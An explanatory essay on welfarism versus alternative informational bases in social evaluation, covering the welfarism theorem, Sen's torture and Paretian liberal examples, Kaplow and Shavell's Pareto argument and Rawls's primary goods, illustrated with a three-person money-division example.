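# Capabilities, resources and primary goods as alternatives to welfare in social evaluation

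## Welfarism and the question of what to compare

A social evaluation ranks states of affairs by how good they are for a society. Governments make such judgements when they choose a tax schedule or share out hospital beds, and economists and moral philosophers look for general rules for making them. Any such rule has to use some facts about people. Officials who want to know which of two households is worse off could compare incomes, contentment, health, or what the members are free to do, and these comparisons often give different answers. For most of the twentieth century economists, at least in their theoretical work, compared people by their satisfaction or by the fulfilment of their preferences. From about 1970 the philosophers John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin and the economist Amartya Sen, among others, proposed comparing something else, such as a person's stock of all-purpose goods or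 the things a person is able to do and be. What to compare is a separate question from how equally to distribute it, and people who agree on one often disagree on the other.

The informational basis of a method of social evaluation is the set of facts about people that the method may use. Sen (2011), in *The Informational Basis of Social Choice*, gives the example of majority voting, which counts people's votes and takes no direct account of whether the voters are rich or destitute, or of how strongly they care. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, had already applied this idea to moral principles in general. Adopting a principle means treating certain kinds of information as inadmissible, so two situations that differ only in those respects must be judged the same. This suggests testing any proposal in this field by finding two situations that seem to differ in a way that matters and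 checking whether the proposal could ever rank them differently.

### Profiles, orderings and the Pareto principle

The formal framework has a set of possible states of society and a fixed number of people, n. Utility is a number representing a person's satisfaction or the fulfilment of their preferences (the difference will matter later). A utility profile contains one utility function for each person, so it assigns each state x the n numbers U1(x) to Un(x). A social ordering ranks all the states from better to worse, allowing ties. It must cover every pair of states and be transitive: if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. In *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) treat a method of social evaluation as a function from utility profiles to social orderings. This definition allows the ranking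 to depend on things other than utility. For example, an evaluator could rank a state higher because it has a free press, even if nobody there is happier for it.

The Pareto principle is the least controversial link between the profile and the ordering. If everyone is better off in x than in y, then x is better. Pareto indifference adds that if everyone is equally well off in both, the two are equally good. A stronger version of the principle counts x as better when at least one person gains and nobody loses. None of these conditions ranks x and y when one person gains and another loses, as happens in nearly every real decision.

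Welfarism is the view that the ranking of states depends only on how well off each person is in them. Two states with the same list of utilities must tie, whatever else is true of them. One can simply assert this, but it also follows from conditions that look much weaker. Blackorby and colleagues set out the standard theorem, which uses three:

- The method must work for every possible utility profile.
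- The ranking of any two states must depend only on people's utilities in those two states, and not on their utilities in some third state (independence).
- Pareto indifference must hold.

Suppose that in one profile state x yields the utility list u and state y yields the list v, while in another profile two different states, z and w, yield the same two lists. The method works for every profile, so it works for one in which x and z both yield u while y and w both yield v. In that profile Pareto indifference makes x exactly as good as z, and y exactly as good as w, so x is better than y if and only if z is better than w. By independence, x and y are ranked there as they were in the first profile, and z and w as they were in the second. The ranking of x and y in the first profile must therefore match the ranking of z and w in the second. (If the pairs overlap, the proof needs a further state,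 so the theorem assumes at least three.) The ranking of any two states thus depends only on their utility lists.

Welfarism relies heavily on Pareto indifference, which is more contestable than it seems. Backhouse, Baujard and Nishizawa (2020) give a simple case in *Revisiting the history of welfare economics*. If people care only about their own incomes, and the political regime does not affect incomes, a welfarist economist has no grounds for considering whether they live in a democracy or a dictatorship. Anyone who thinks democracy has value beyond what people get out of it must give up Pareto indifference.

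### Utilitarianism in three parts

Utilitarianism, the best-known welfarist doctrine, combines three claims that Sen separated. Consequentialism is the claim that choices of acts, rules or institutions should be judged by the states of affairs they lead to. Welfarism is the claim that those states should be judged only by people's utilities, and the third claim is that those utilities should be added up. Separating the claims lets critics specify which ones they reject. Sen (1979), in *Utilitarianism and Welfarism*, for instance, criticised utilitarianism without disputing consequentialism.

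A welfarist need not add up utilities. Maximin on utility ranks states by the utility of the worst-off person in each. Leximin adds a tie-break: if the worst-off are equally badly off, it compares the next worst-off, and so on up. *Equality of What?* (Sen 1979) uses a two-person example to show how far leximin is from utilitarianism. Leximin ranks a state with utilities (3, 2) above both (10, 1) and (4, 1), because the worse-off person has 2 rather than 1. Utilitarianism ranks states by the sum of utilities, so it puts (10, 1) above (3, 2), by 11 to 5, and ranks (4, 1) and (3, 2) equally. Leximin and utilitarianism are both welfarist because they need only the lists of utilities. Sen also points out that people often wrongly attribute maximin on utility to Rawls, who applied his principle to primary goods.

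A range of compromises lies between ranking outcomes by the sum of utilities and ranking them by the minimum. Blackorby and colleagues focus mostly on "generalised utilitarianism", which applies an increasing function to each utility and then adds the results. If the function flattens out as utility rises, as a square root does, a gain to a badly-off person raises the total more than an equal gain to a well-off one.

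The rules also require different comparisons between people. To use the sum, an evaluator must be able to say whether Ann gains more than Bill loses, but need not know which of them was better off to begin with. Maximin requires a judgement of who is worst off, but no measure of gains or losses. An evaluator who can make neither comparison can use neither rule, which was roughly the position of economists in the 1930s.

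### How welfarism became the default in economics

Jeremy Bentham proposed in the late eighteenth century to judge the social interest by adding up individual utilities, and the British economists who followed him built welfare economics on that idea. Arthur Pigou gave the fullest statement in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He narrowed the subject to "economic welfare", the part of welfare that can be brought, directly or indirectly, into relation with a measure in money, but he did not think this was all that mattered. In a 1912 book, which Aldrich examines in *Good, Economic Welfare, and the National Dividend* (2023), he had used "welfare" to mean the same as "good", with economic welfare as one component. Later economists reduced his programme to maximising the sum of utilities. Suzumura (2016), in *Pigou's "Old" Welfare Economics, Hicks's Farewell to Welfarism, and Sen's Non-Consequentialist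 Economics*, doubts that this is faithful, because Pigou was looking for workable remedies for visible misery and had little interest in designing the best possible economy.

In 1932 the London economist Lionel Robbins objected to adding up people's utilities. Doing so requires comparing one person's satisfaction with another's, and he argued that no observation could settle such a comparison. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind," he wrote in 1938. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) remarks that critics could more naturally have complained that utilitarians neglect distribution. Robbins's objection instead left the subject with even less information. His own position was milder than its reputation. According to Suzumura, he never told economists to stop making comparisons between people, only to stop claiming scientific authority for them, and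 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* notes that in 1981 he called such comparisons useful and necessary.

After Robbins, economists were left with ordinal utility, which records only how a person ranks the options. Any renumbering that keeps the order represents the same preferences, so adding up different people's utilities or comparing their levels is meaningless. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks tried to extend the Pareto principle with hypothetical payments. In Kaldor's version, a change counts as an improvement if the gainers could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they ever pay. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that this kind of test can recommend moving from x to y and then back. Abram Bergson (1938) and Paul Samuelson (1947) instead proposed a "social welfare function", which ranks states of the economy according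 to some ethical view. Samuelson allowed this to be anyone's view, including a despot's or a misanthrope's. The general idea is therefore not welfarist, strictly speaking, but the version economists actually used was, because it made social welfare a function of individual utilities alone.

Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 how a social welfare function could be built from individual rankings. He proved that no method can satisfy the Pareto principle, independence and transitivity for every possible set of individual rankings, except by making one person a dictator. Many economists thought this was very bad news for welfare economics. Sen began to argue in 1970 that the impossibility arose because Arrow's framework allowed too little information. Measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not avoid the impossibility if comparisons between people are still ruled out. Allowing even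 ordinal comparisons, such as "Ann is worse off than Bill", is enough to avoid it.

According to Backhouse and colleagues, Hicks seems to have been the first to use the word "welfarism", in 1959, for the concern with Pigou's economic welfare, and Sen independently coined it again in its present sense in the late 1970s. Hicks used the word while announcing that he had given up the view. His example was competition policy, where he thought the textbook theory of monopoly left out the security, freedom and equity that lawmakers were really arguing about. Suzumura reads Hicks as rejecting welfarism in the broad sense as well as Pigou's narrower category, and the example supports this reading.

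Introducing a volume of studies on economists from Walras and Marshall to Arrow and Sen, Backhouse and colleagues argue that the leading figures relied on equality, rights or justice whenever they turned to practical questions. On this account, welfarism was economists' default in theory, but they followed it much less in the advice they gave.

### Three readings of "well off"

Welfarism bases social evaluation only on how well off people are, without specifying what that means. Backhouse and colleagues therefore distinguish a broad sense of welfarism, which allows any account of individual welfare, from a narrow sense, which allows only subjective utility, usually ordinal.

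Bentham's followers used "utility" to mean satisfaction, a state of mind. The ordinalists used it to mean preference, which a person can fulfil without feeling anything. Blackorby and colleagues defend a broader reading, following the philosophers James Griffin and L. W. Sumner, in which utility measures how good a person's whole life is from that person's own point of view. It covers enjoyment and the absence of pain, but also health, length of life, autonomy, understanding, accomplishment and good relationships. It can differ from what the person actually prefers, since people may be misinformed, irrational or altruistic. Blackorby and colleagues want this breadth because they find Pareto indifference attractive only if utility captures everything of value to individuals. The broader reading makes welfarism more plausible but harder to apply, because somebody has to decide how to weigh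 goods such as health and friendship against each other.

Sen points out in his Nobel lecture that the mathematics does not determine what the numbers represent, so once interpersonal comparisons are allowed again, the question is still "interpersonal comparison of what?" An evaluator could apply the same formulas, such as the sum or the minimum, to an index of goods or freedoms instead of welfare, and only the informational basis would change.

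### An example: Ada, Ben and Cleo

An example with invented numbers illustrates the differences and can be used for the rival proposals too. There are 120 units of money to divide among three people.

| Person | Circumstances | Satisfaction from m units of money |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | Uses a wheelchair and must spend 30 to get about as the others do for free; cheerful | m |
| Ben | Has expensive tastes | m / 2 |
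| Cleo | Neither | m |

Ada and Ben are based on examples in Sen's *Equality of What?*, which describes a disabled man whose jolly disposition leaves him no worse off in utility than anyone else, and people who need champagne and caviar to get the satisfaction others get from a sandwich and a beer.

Suppose first that the aim is equal satisfaction, at some level s. Ada needs s units of money, Ben 2s and Cleo s, 4s in total, so 120 units bring each of them to a level of 30. Ada and Cleo get 30 units each and Ben gets 60. Maximin gives the same division, because lifting all three above 30 would cost more than 120 units.

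Maximising the sum gives a very different result. A unit of money produces one unit of satisfaction for Ada or Cleo but only half a unit for Ben, so Ben gets nothing. Any division of the 120 between Ada and Cleo gives the same total, whether they get 60 each or Cleo gets it all. These results depend on satisfaction rising in a straight line with money. If each further unit of money added a little less satisfaction than the one before, Ben would normally get something, though still less than the other two.

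A compromise rule lands in between. Maximising the sum of the square roots of satisfaction gives Ada and Cleo 48 each and Ben 24.

| Rule | Money (Ada / Ben / Cleo) | Satisfaction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal satisfaction, also maximin | 30 / 60 / 30 | 30 / 30 / 30 | 90 |
| Largest sum | Ben 0; Ada and Cleo share 120 in any way | for example 60 / 0 / 60 | 120 |
| Largest sum of square roots | 48 / 24 / 48 | 48 / 12 / 48 | 108 |

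The Pareto principle alone settles almost nothing here. It rules out throwing money away, but switching from one division of the full 120 to another always makes someone better off and someone else worse off. An economist who accepted Robbins's objection to interpersonal comparisons of utility could not draw up the table, because to them the statement that Ben gets half as much satisfaction as Cleo has no content. Doubling all of Ben's numbers would describe his preferences equally well and would make him indistinguishable from her.

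Ada's mobility cost plays no part in any of these solutions. If it were 60 instead of 30, or zero, every row of the table would be the same as long as she stayed as cheerful. Under equal satisfaction she spends her whole 30 on getting about and has nothing left, while Ben receives twice her share because of his tastes. It is disputed whether this is a fault in welfarism or only in measuring people by their satisfaction. An evaluator who adopted the richer reading could judge that a cheerful person who cannot easily leave the house is less well off than her mood suggests, and give her a lower number. Equalising well-being would then give Ada more than 30. How much more would depend on the size of that reduction, which cannot be worked out from her satisfaction.

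## Sen's case against welfarism and the replies, from 1970

A better measure of well-being might answer the objection about cheerful Ada. Sen ruled out this reply in his best-known example against welfarism, published in 1979, by stipulating that the utility numbers measure well-being correctly. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2002) tabulated the example in *In Defense of Welfarism*, where they argued against his conclusion.

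### Food or torture

A poor person is hungry, and a rich person has plenty to eat. Some of the rich person's food could go to the poor one. Alternatively, no food changes hands, but the poor person, who is a sadist, is free to torture the rich one. Nobody else gains or loses in either case.

| | Start | Food transfer | Torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor person | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Rich person | 100 | 80 | 80 |

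The food transfer raises the sum of utilities from 140 to 150 and the lowest utility from 40 to 70, so utilitarians, supporters of maximin and any other welfarist with even a slight preference for equality approve of it. But the torture state has the same list of utilities as the food state, so Pareto indifference makes the two equally good. Welfarism ignores how they differ, in who eats and who suffers at whose hands. If the food state is better than the start, then by transitivity so is the torture state. A welfarist must therefore either approve the torture or deny that feeding the hungry person was an improvement.

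Sen concluded that Pareto indifference must be rejected. A small change to the numbers makes this position harder to accept. If the torture state gave 71 and 81 instead of 70 and 80, both people would be better off under torture, so anyone who still ranked food above torture would also violate the ordinary Pareto principle.

Changing the formula for combining utilities does not help the welfarist here. Leximin avoids Sen's complaint that utilitarians would give a disabled person less income than a "pleasure-wizard", because that is an objection to adding up utilities, but the torture still counts as an improvement under leximin.

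### Where a pleasure comes from

Rawls had made a related objection in 1971. Some people enjoy discriminating against others or seeing them have less liberty, and a utilitarian has to weigh this satisfaction by its intensity, like any other. On Rawls's own theory, they have no claim to this enjoyment because it depends on violating a principle they would have accepted in the "original position", an imagined situation in which people choose principles without knowing who they will turn out to be.

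Sen pointed out that this is an argument against welfarism in general, and that it is stronger than it needs to be. A critic need not hold that such pleasures are wrong in themselves, and can instead disregard them or give them some weight, but less than the pleasure of food or leisure. John Stuart Mill had already denied that there is "parity" between sources of utility. Without parity, an evaluator has to know where a pleasure came from as well as how strong it is, and the list of utilities does not include the source. Many people will agree that any pleasure has some value, but welfarism also requires that only the intensity of pleasures counts when they are weighed against each other, which Sen thinks is much more dubious.

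Pigou would not have accepted that either. Benicourt (2008), in *Amartya Sen's Misleading Conception of Utilitarianism*, quotes a passage in which Pigou calls some satisfactions better in their nature than others, whatever their later effects. He therefore allowed that a government might be right to prefer a situation with less welfare and more goodness.

Some moral claims do not concern anyone's level of well-being. In Sen's example, a woman who earns less than the men doing the same job can demand equal pay because she does the same work, without showing that she is worse off than they are. Similarly, someone who objects to exploitation may believe that workers deserve what they have produced. These claims pose a different problem for welfarism than hunger or cold do. An evaluator could include hunger and cold in a richer measure of well-being, but that measure would not obviously capture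 the claim to equal pay.

### The Paretian liberal

In 1970 Sen published a proof that individual rights can conflict with the Pareto principle. He assumed that a liberal society lets each person decide the social ranking of at least one pair of states. The philosopher Isaac Levi, in *Liberty and welfare* (1982), quotes Sen's example that a person should be able to have their own walls pink rather than white if everything else stays the same.

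Sen's best-known case concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, usually called Prude and Lewd. Either Prude reads it, or Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Blackorby and colleagues retell the story with a violent film, and their utilities fit the book equally well:

| | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Lewd | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd would like to read it, but would rather Prude did, because it might open his eyes. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is for Prude to decide, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads". Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is for Lewd to decide, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads". But both have more utility when Prude reads than when Lewd reads, so the Pareto principle puts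 "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads". The rankings form a cycle, with each state ranked below another. So no method that works for every possible set of individual preferences can satisfy the Pareto principle and also give two people rights of this kind.

This argument needs only the weakest version of the Pareto principle, which applies when everyone strictly gains. Giving up Pareto indifference, which was enough to reject the torture, therefore does not help here. A welfarist can still choose easily, because both the sum of utilities and the lowest utility are highest when Prude reads. Utilitarianism and maximin therefore both favour that state, even though he would rather not read the book. A welfarist would rank three wage agreements with the same utilities in the same way.

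Blackorby and colleagues reply that such rights are justified partly because private choices affect the person who makes them much more than anyone else. That is not so in their numerical example. Compared with nobody reading the book, Lewd gains 1 and Prude loses 2 if Lewd reads it, while Prude loses 1 and Lewd gains 2 if Prude reads it. They would grant the rights only where the justification holds, for instance where each person cares only about their own reading, and in such profiles the circle does not arise. This removes the paradox, but a person's right to read a book then lapses once others mind strongly enough, which is when the person is most likely to need it.

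Other critics think that Sen misdescribed rights. Levi reports Peter Bernholz's observation that libertarians let individuals determine features of the world, such as the colour of their own walls, rather than the social ranking. Robert Nozick proposed that rights restrict the set of states from which society may choose, and Peter Gärdenfors combined the two ideas. On this view an evaluator can rank "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads" and still hold that nobody may make Prude read. The evaluator can keep the welfarist ranking but must give up consequentialism, because society's choices no longer follow the ranking. Sen replied that "social ordering" is ambiguous. If it means an ordering of what society ought to choose, the conflict returns, because society would be passing over a state that both people prefer.

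### The welfarism theorem with other facts included

The examples show that welfarists must accept some uncomfortable verdicts. The welfarism theorem shows how little a person has to assume to be committed to them. The standard version, set out earlier, keeps everything except utilities fixed in the background, so it cannot show how a method would respond if the press became free or someone suffered torture. Blackorby and colleagues therefore proved a version in which these facts can vary as well. Each profile now gives every state a list of utilities and a set of non-welfare facts. The axioms become:

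- Unlimited domain: the method must produce an ordering for every combination of utilities and non-welfare facts, however unlikely.
- Binary independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking of two states must depend only on the utilities and the non-welfare facts in those two states.
- Pareto indifference: unchanged, since it mentions only how well off people are.

Independence, in this form, allows non-welfare facts to count. For example, a method that ranks every state with a free press above every state without one satisfies it. But a method that satisfies all three axioms must ignore non-welfare facts entirely.

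The proof compares profiles 1 and 4 in the table below. Both give state x the utility list u and state y the utility list v, but the facts are f and g in profile 1 and f′ and g′ in profile 4. The aim is to show that the method must rank x and y the same way in both. Unlimited domain requires the method to also handle profiles 2 and 3, which the proof uses as intermediate steps.

| Profile | x | y | z | w |
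|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u, f | v, g | anything | anything |
| 2 | u, f | v, g | u, f′ | v, g′ |
| 3 | u, f′ | v, g′ | u, f′ | v, g′ |
| 4 | u, f′ | v, g′ | anything | anything |

Like the standard proof, the argument alternates between independence and Pareto indifference. Independence implies that x and y are ranked the same way in profiles 1 and 2, z and w in profiles 2 and 3, and x and y again in profiles 3 and 4. In profiles 2 and 3, Pareto indifference makes x tie with z and y with w, so x and y are ranked the same way as z and w. The ranking of x and y is therefore the same in profiles 1 and 4. If there are only three states, the proof needs more intermediate profiles.

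Sen's numbers fit this proof if u is (70, 80), v is (40, 100), f is the transfer of food, f′ is the torture, and g and g′ are the unchanged starting point. Sen's own argument treats food and torture as options in one profile, but the theorem also covers an evaluator who faces only one of them at a time. Anyone who approves of the food in profile 1 must approve of the torture in profile 4.

Each axiom rules out a way of avoiding welfarism. Without unlimited domain, an evaluator could decline to rank profiles in which torture does as much good as food. In *Multi-Profile Welfarism*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2004) consider the objection that facts such as an extreme disability may limit how well off a person can be, so that some combinations of facts and well-being could never occur. They answer that they use profiles to investigate a method's properties, and that unlikely profiles should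 be included for this purpose. Without independence, the ranking of two states could depend on facts about a third. Without Pareto indifference, one state could be better than another even though everyone is equally well off in both.

Blackorby and colleagues defend Pareto indifference with a principle they call minimal individual goodness, which says that one state can be better than another only if it is better for at least one person. They worry that an evaluator who rejects this principle may recommend "empty gestures" that benefit nobody and may harm some people. By this standard, preferring food to torture in Sen's example is an empty gesture, but most people would probably doubt the standard before the preference.

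The proof also relies on transitivity. Nebel (2024), in *A choice-functional characterization of welfarism*, gives a case with three states, a, b and c, where a and b give everyone the same welfare. Suppose a ties with b, and b ties with c, but a is better than c. Pareto indifference holds, since a and b tie. But a and b compare differently with c, so something other than welfare must be affecting the ranking. Transitivity rules such cases out.

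An evaluator can give up transitivity and still be a welfarist. Nebel considers a majority rule that permits choosing x over y if x is better for at least as many people as it is worse for. This rule can produce cycles, but it uses only information about how well off each person is. He therefore defines welfarism as the view that which options in a menu are acceptable depends only on how well off each person would be in the available options. Welfarism in this sense follows from a version of Pareto indifference for choices, together with two conditions that limit how adding or removing redundant options (those that duplicate the welfare distribution of another option) can change what is acceptable.

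### Can a welfarist explain the ban on torture?

In *Welfarism*, an early reply to Sen, Ng (1981) argued that social welfare should depend only on individual welfares. He called the prohibition of torture and the protection of personal liberty "non-basic" value judgements. He thought people are right to hold them, because following them consistently prevents damage to attitudes and social harmony that would lower welfare in the long run. He treated income equality similarly, as a rough stand-in for welfare when information is poor.

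Blackorby and colleagues question the facts in Sen's example. They say the belief that torture is bad rests on what torture does to people, who suffer terribly at the time and, if they survive, for years afterwards. The example combines this belief with the implausible assumptions that torturing someone can make up for not having enough to eat and that losing some food is as bad as being tortured. They also doubt that torture could leave everyone else unaffected. No reasonable government would pass a law allowing one named person to torture another, and a more general law would probably make people behave much worse.

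These replies give a welfarist good reasons to ban torture in any actual society. They do not change the verdict in the example, where the numbers already include the victim's suffering and nobody else is affected. Ng's position implies that the torture there is as good as the food. A welfarist can accept this and argue that feelings about torture, which people acquire in the real world, are unreliable guides to such a strange case. But Blackorby and colleagues cannot dismiss the case as too strange, because their theorem assumes that a method must rank every possible profile.

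Rawls's example is also harder to dismiss as unrealistic. Plenty of people have enjoyed having higher status than others, and a large majority can get great satisfaction from the low position of a small minority. A welfarist can reply that the minority always loses more than the majority gains, but that is an empirical claim and could be wrong. A welfarist could also deny that this enjoyment makes people better off, which changes the account of well-being.

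Benicourt offers another defence, based on what the classical utilitarians wrote. Sen associates Henry Sidgwick with the view that utility is the fulfilment of desires, but Sidgwick defined happiness as the surplus of pleasure over pain. Benicourt also argues that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick saw most rights and freedoms as pleasures in themselves, and hence part of happiness, rather than merely as means to it. This reading may be fairer to the utilitarians, but it makes the value of a freedom depend on how much people enjoy having it, so it gives little weight to the freedom of people who have grown content without it.

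### Kaplow and Shavell's argument from the Pareto principle

Many people who reject welfarism still accept the Pareto principle, at least when everybody strictly gains. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (2001) argued in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* that the two positions are incompatible. They considered methods that assign a score to each complete description of the world. If the score depends on anything besides people's utilities, and changes continuously with the amount of some good, then in some situation the method will rank one state above another even though everyone prefers the second.

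If a method is not welfarist, it must give different scores to some pair of states with the same utilities. Giving everyone in the lower-scoring state a little more of the good makes them all better off than in the other state. Because the score changes continuously, a small enough gift will not close the gap, so the method still gives a higher score to the state that everyone likes less. The version of the torture example with utilities of 71 and 81 has the same structure.

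Their targets included rewarding people on merit, making the punishment fit the crime, and judging policies by people's capabilities instead of their utilities. To illustrate the last of these, suppose that Ada, Ben and Cleo have the 120 units of money they share under equal satisfaction only after the town has spent 3 units on ramps, and that Ada cannot get about at all without the ramps. If the town scraps them, each person gets one more unit, so Ada has 31, Ben 61 and Cleo 31. If Ada stays as cheerful as before, their satisfaction rises from 30 each to 31, 30.5 and 31. An evaluator who keeps the ramps for the sake of what Ada can do has chosen a state in which everyone is less satisfied.

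Whether this is a fault depends on what the utility numbers measure. If Ada understands what she is giving up and still prefers the money, overruling all three people seems high-handed. If her cheerfulness hides how much she has lost, scrapping the ramps does not make everyone better off, so keeping them does not violate a Pareto principle about well-being. Kaplow and Shavell's argument is therefore strongest against evaluators who agree that the numbers measure well-being correctly but want to give weight to something else as well.

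Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment under the same title, accepted the proof but argued that it rests on strong assumptions and does not apply to every non-welfarist principle. The proof concerns a single society with a single profile of utilities. Social choice theorists also require a welfarist method to rank lists of utilities the same way in every profile, and deriving this condition from the Pareto principle involves assuming transitivity and independence as well.

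Suppose a method counts a hardworking person's utility twice. If Ann works hard and Bill does not, it maximises 2A + B, where A and B are their utilities. If only Bill works hard, it maximises A + 2B. Each formula uses only utilities and respects the Pareto principle, but an evaluator has to know who works hard to choose between them. Blackorby and colleagues use a similar case to motivate an anonymity axiom, which requires the social ordering to stay the same when two people swap both their utilities and their personal characteristics. Combined with their other axioms, it gives everyone's utility equal weight.

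Kaplow and Shavell (2004) replied that the comment was correct but irrelevant to their purpose, because the principles they were attacking do more than vary the formula between societies. Someone who thinks that the punishment should fit the crime will distinguish between two regimes in the same society, even if everyone's utility is the same in both. Kaplow and Shavell are right about these principles, as people usually hold them.

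It leaves open whether a defender of fairness could revise them, and the legal scholar Howard Chang had already suggested how. In *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000), he observes that fairness can break ties between states that a welfarist ranks equally. In Sen's example, this ranks the food transfer above the torture when the utilities are the same, without violating any Pareto principle that requires someone to gain. But the method is not continuous. If torture made both people very slightly better off, it would rank above the food transfer, which will not satisfy anyone troubled by Sen's example. Kaplow and Shavell similarly object that under Chang's theories the tiniest saving in administrative costs can outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang replies that this happens only when everyone would prefer the saving, and so would agree to waive their right to fair treatment.

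Chang's own proposal starts from the fairest available state and replaces it only with a state that everyone prefers. In the book example, the fairest state is the one where Lewd reads and Prude does not have to, but both would rather have Prude read, so "Prude reads" ranks first. If Lewd could not read the book, Prude could refuse to read it, and "nobody reads" would rank above "Prude reads". The ranking of those two states thus depends on whether a third is available, which violates independence. Kaplow and Shavell call such violations absurd, but Chang thinks they follow from taking seriously the rights that people are free to waive. Economists who compare people by equivalent income also keep the Pareto principle by giving up independence.

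### Widening the notion of well-being

Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of well-being. Blackorby and colleagues use a broad one, which they want to reflect what a person would want if fully informed and, possibly, autonomous. Sumner, one of the philosophers they follow, sees well-being as life satisfaction, which includes feeling that one's life is rewarding and judging that it is going well. He accepts people's judgments of their lives as long as they are informed and autonomous.

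They also argue that welfarists can use Sen's own theory. In that theory, functionings are what people do and are, and capabilities are their opportunities to achieve functionings. If an evaluator can rank all combinations of functionings and capabilities by how good they are for a person, that ranking can serve as the measure of well-being, and the evaluator can then apply the sum, leximin or any other welfarist formula to it. Sen would not call the result welfarist, because he uses the word for evaluation based on utility alone. He says that an evaluator who also counts directly whether a person is hungry, cold or oppressed is not a welfarist.

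The wider notion deals well with Ada. It helps less with the torture example, which assumes that the numbers are accurate on whatever account of well-being is correct. In their 2004 paper, Blackorby and colleagues do allow that well-being has a moral dimension, since most people value being moral agents. An evaluator could conclude that the sadist gets less than 70 out of the torture. But the evaluator would then be using a moral judgement about cruelty to set the number, and would have largely condemned the torture before applying welfarism. The claim to equal pay raises a similar problem. An evaluator could count discrimination as a loss of well-being for the woman and so recommend equal pay, but not for the reason she gave.

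Nebel proves a version of the theorem that holds whatever the "welfare values" are, and he points out that people who reject welfarism can use it by including in these values facts such as which of a person's rights society respects, or how deserving the person is. With values of this kind, a victim of torture and a person who has lost some food no longer have the same entry, so Pareto indifference does not apply to the two states. The theorem then excludes only considerations that do not appear in anybody's entry, such as any value democracy has apart from what it does for citizens.

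Baujard (2022), in *Ethics and technique in welfare economics*, distinguishes technical from ethical welfarism. Technical welfarism ranks states by applying a formula to one entry per person, and almost any theory of justice that looks at individuals can take this form. Ethical welfarism holds that only well-being matters, and how controversial that is depends on what counts as well-being. The claim that only satisfaction matters is bold, and Sen's examples are strong evidence against it. It is much easier to defend the claim that whatever matters does so by making someone's life go better, but that claim settles far fewer questions.

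Widening the notion of well-being also weakens the link between the Pareto principle and what people want. Blackorby and colleagues (2004) note that their Pareto axiom concerns well-being, while the usual one in welfare economics concerns preferences. They add that the two coincide only if preferences and well-being rank the states in the same way. If the rankings differ, a state that everybody prefers may not be better for everybody, and Kaplow and Shavell can no longer appeal to unanimous preference.

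The two sides would still disagree about who decides what is good for a person. Blackorby and colleagues prefer accounts on which a person's good depends at least partly on their own attitudes, actual or informed, and they describe Sen's theory as more objective than these. The two approaches could still reach different conclusions about someone who fully understands the options but does not care about one of the functionings on the evaluator's list.

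## Rawls's primary goods and the problem of an index, from 1971

Any measure of well-being presupposes a view of what makes a life go well, and citizens disagree about that. Rawls thought a society could judge its institutions without settling the disagreement. He compared people by their shares of primary goods, which are the rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and social bases of self-respect that he presumed any citizen would want, whatever else they wanted. A person who hopes to found a monastery and one who hopes to open a restaurant both need legal rights and money, and an evaluator can compare their shares without deciding whose plan is better.

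Rawls disputed whether a society should maximise satisfaction at all, but he did not claim that satisfaction is impossible to measure. He wrote in 1971 that scepticism about comparing people's satisfaction often rested on questionable views, and that it would be irrational to pursue one aim rather than another merely because it is easier to measure. Primary goods had the advantage of providing a public standard. Anyone can check whether the law protects freedom of conscience, or roughly how much a citizen earns, and people with opposed aims can accept the result. He saw no prospect of similar agreement on how to measure happiness.

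Economists were slow to notice this change from utility to primary goods. Sen, Arrow and Rawls taught a joint course on social justice at Harvard in 1968. Gilardone (2011), in *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen*, quotes Sen's recollection that he was the only one there to defend interpersonal comparisons of utility. Rawls was unsympathetic to such comparisons but willing to compare people by an index of primary goods. Even so, Gilardone shows that Sen attributed maximin on utility to Rawls until 1979, when he corrected the mistake.

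### The list and the two principles

Rawls divided the social primary goods under five headings in an essay of 1982:

- the basic liberties, such as freedom of thought and association, the political liberties and the integrity of the person;
- freedom of movement and a free choice of occupation, with a variety of opportunities to choose from;
- the powers that go with offices and positions of responsibility;
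- income and wealth;
- the social bases of self-respect, meaning the features of institutions that citizens normally need if they are to have a sense of their own worth.

Health, intelligence and imagination are also useful for almost any plan, but Rawls classed them as natural goods because institutions influence them without distributing them directly. He left them out of the comparison.

Rawls proposed two principles for distributing social primary goods. The first gives everyone an equal right to the most extensive set of basic liberties that all can have together. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they (a) bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged and (b) are attached to positions open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity. Condition (a) is the difference principle.

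The first principle has priority over the second, and (b) over (a). Rawls called this order "lexical" because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Under this order, a government may not raise incomes by restricting anyone's basic liberties, however large the gain.

The difference principle therefore applies last, once equal liberties and fair opportunity are in place. It ranks institutions by what the least advantaged can expect over a whole life. An evaluator needs an index to identify the least advantaged and to judge what benefits them. The index is a rule that combines amounts of the remaining goods (powers, income, wealth and the bases of self-respect) into one number.

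### Ada, Ben and Cleo with money as the only good

If money is the only good that varies, the index is just the amount of money. The difference principle then gives Ada, Ben and Cleo 40 each of the 120 units, because any other division would leave someone with less. Ben gets 20 fewer than he would under equal satisfaction, because his expensive tastes no longer count. Ada spends 30 of her 40 on getting about and has 10 left for everything else. Cases like hers led Sen to complain that such a comparison makes a fetish of goods by ignoring what they do for people.

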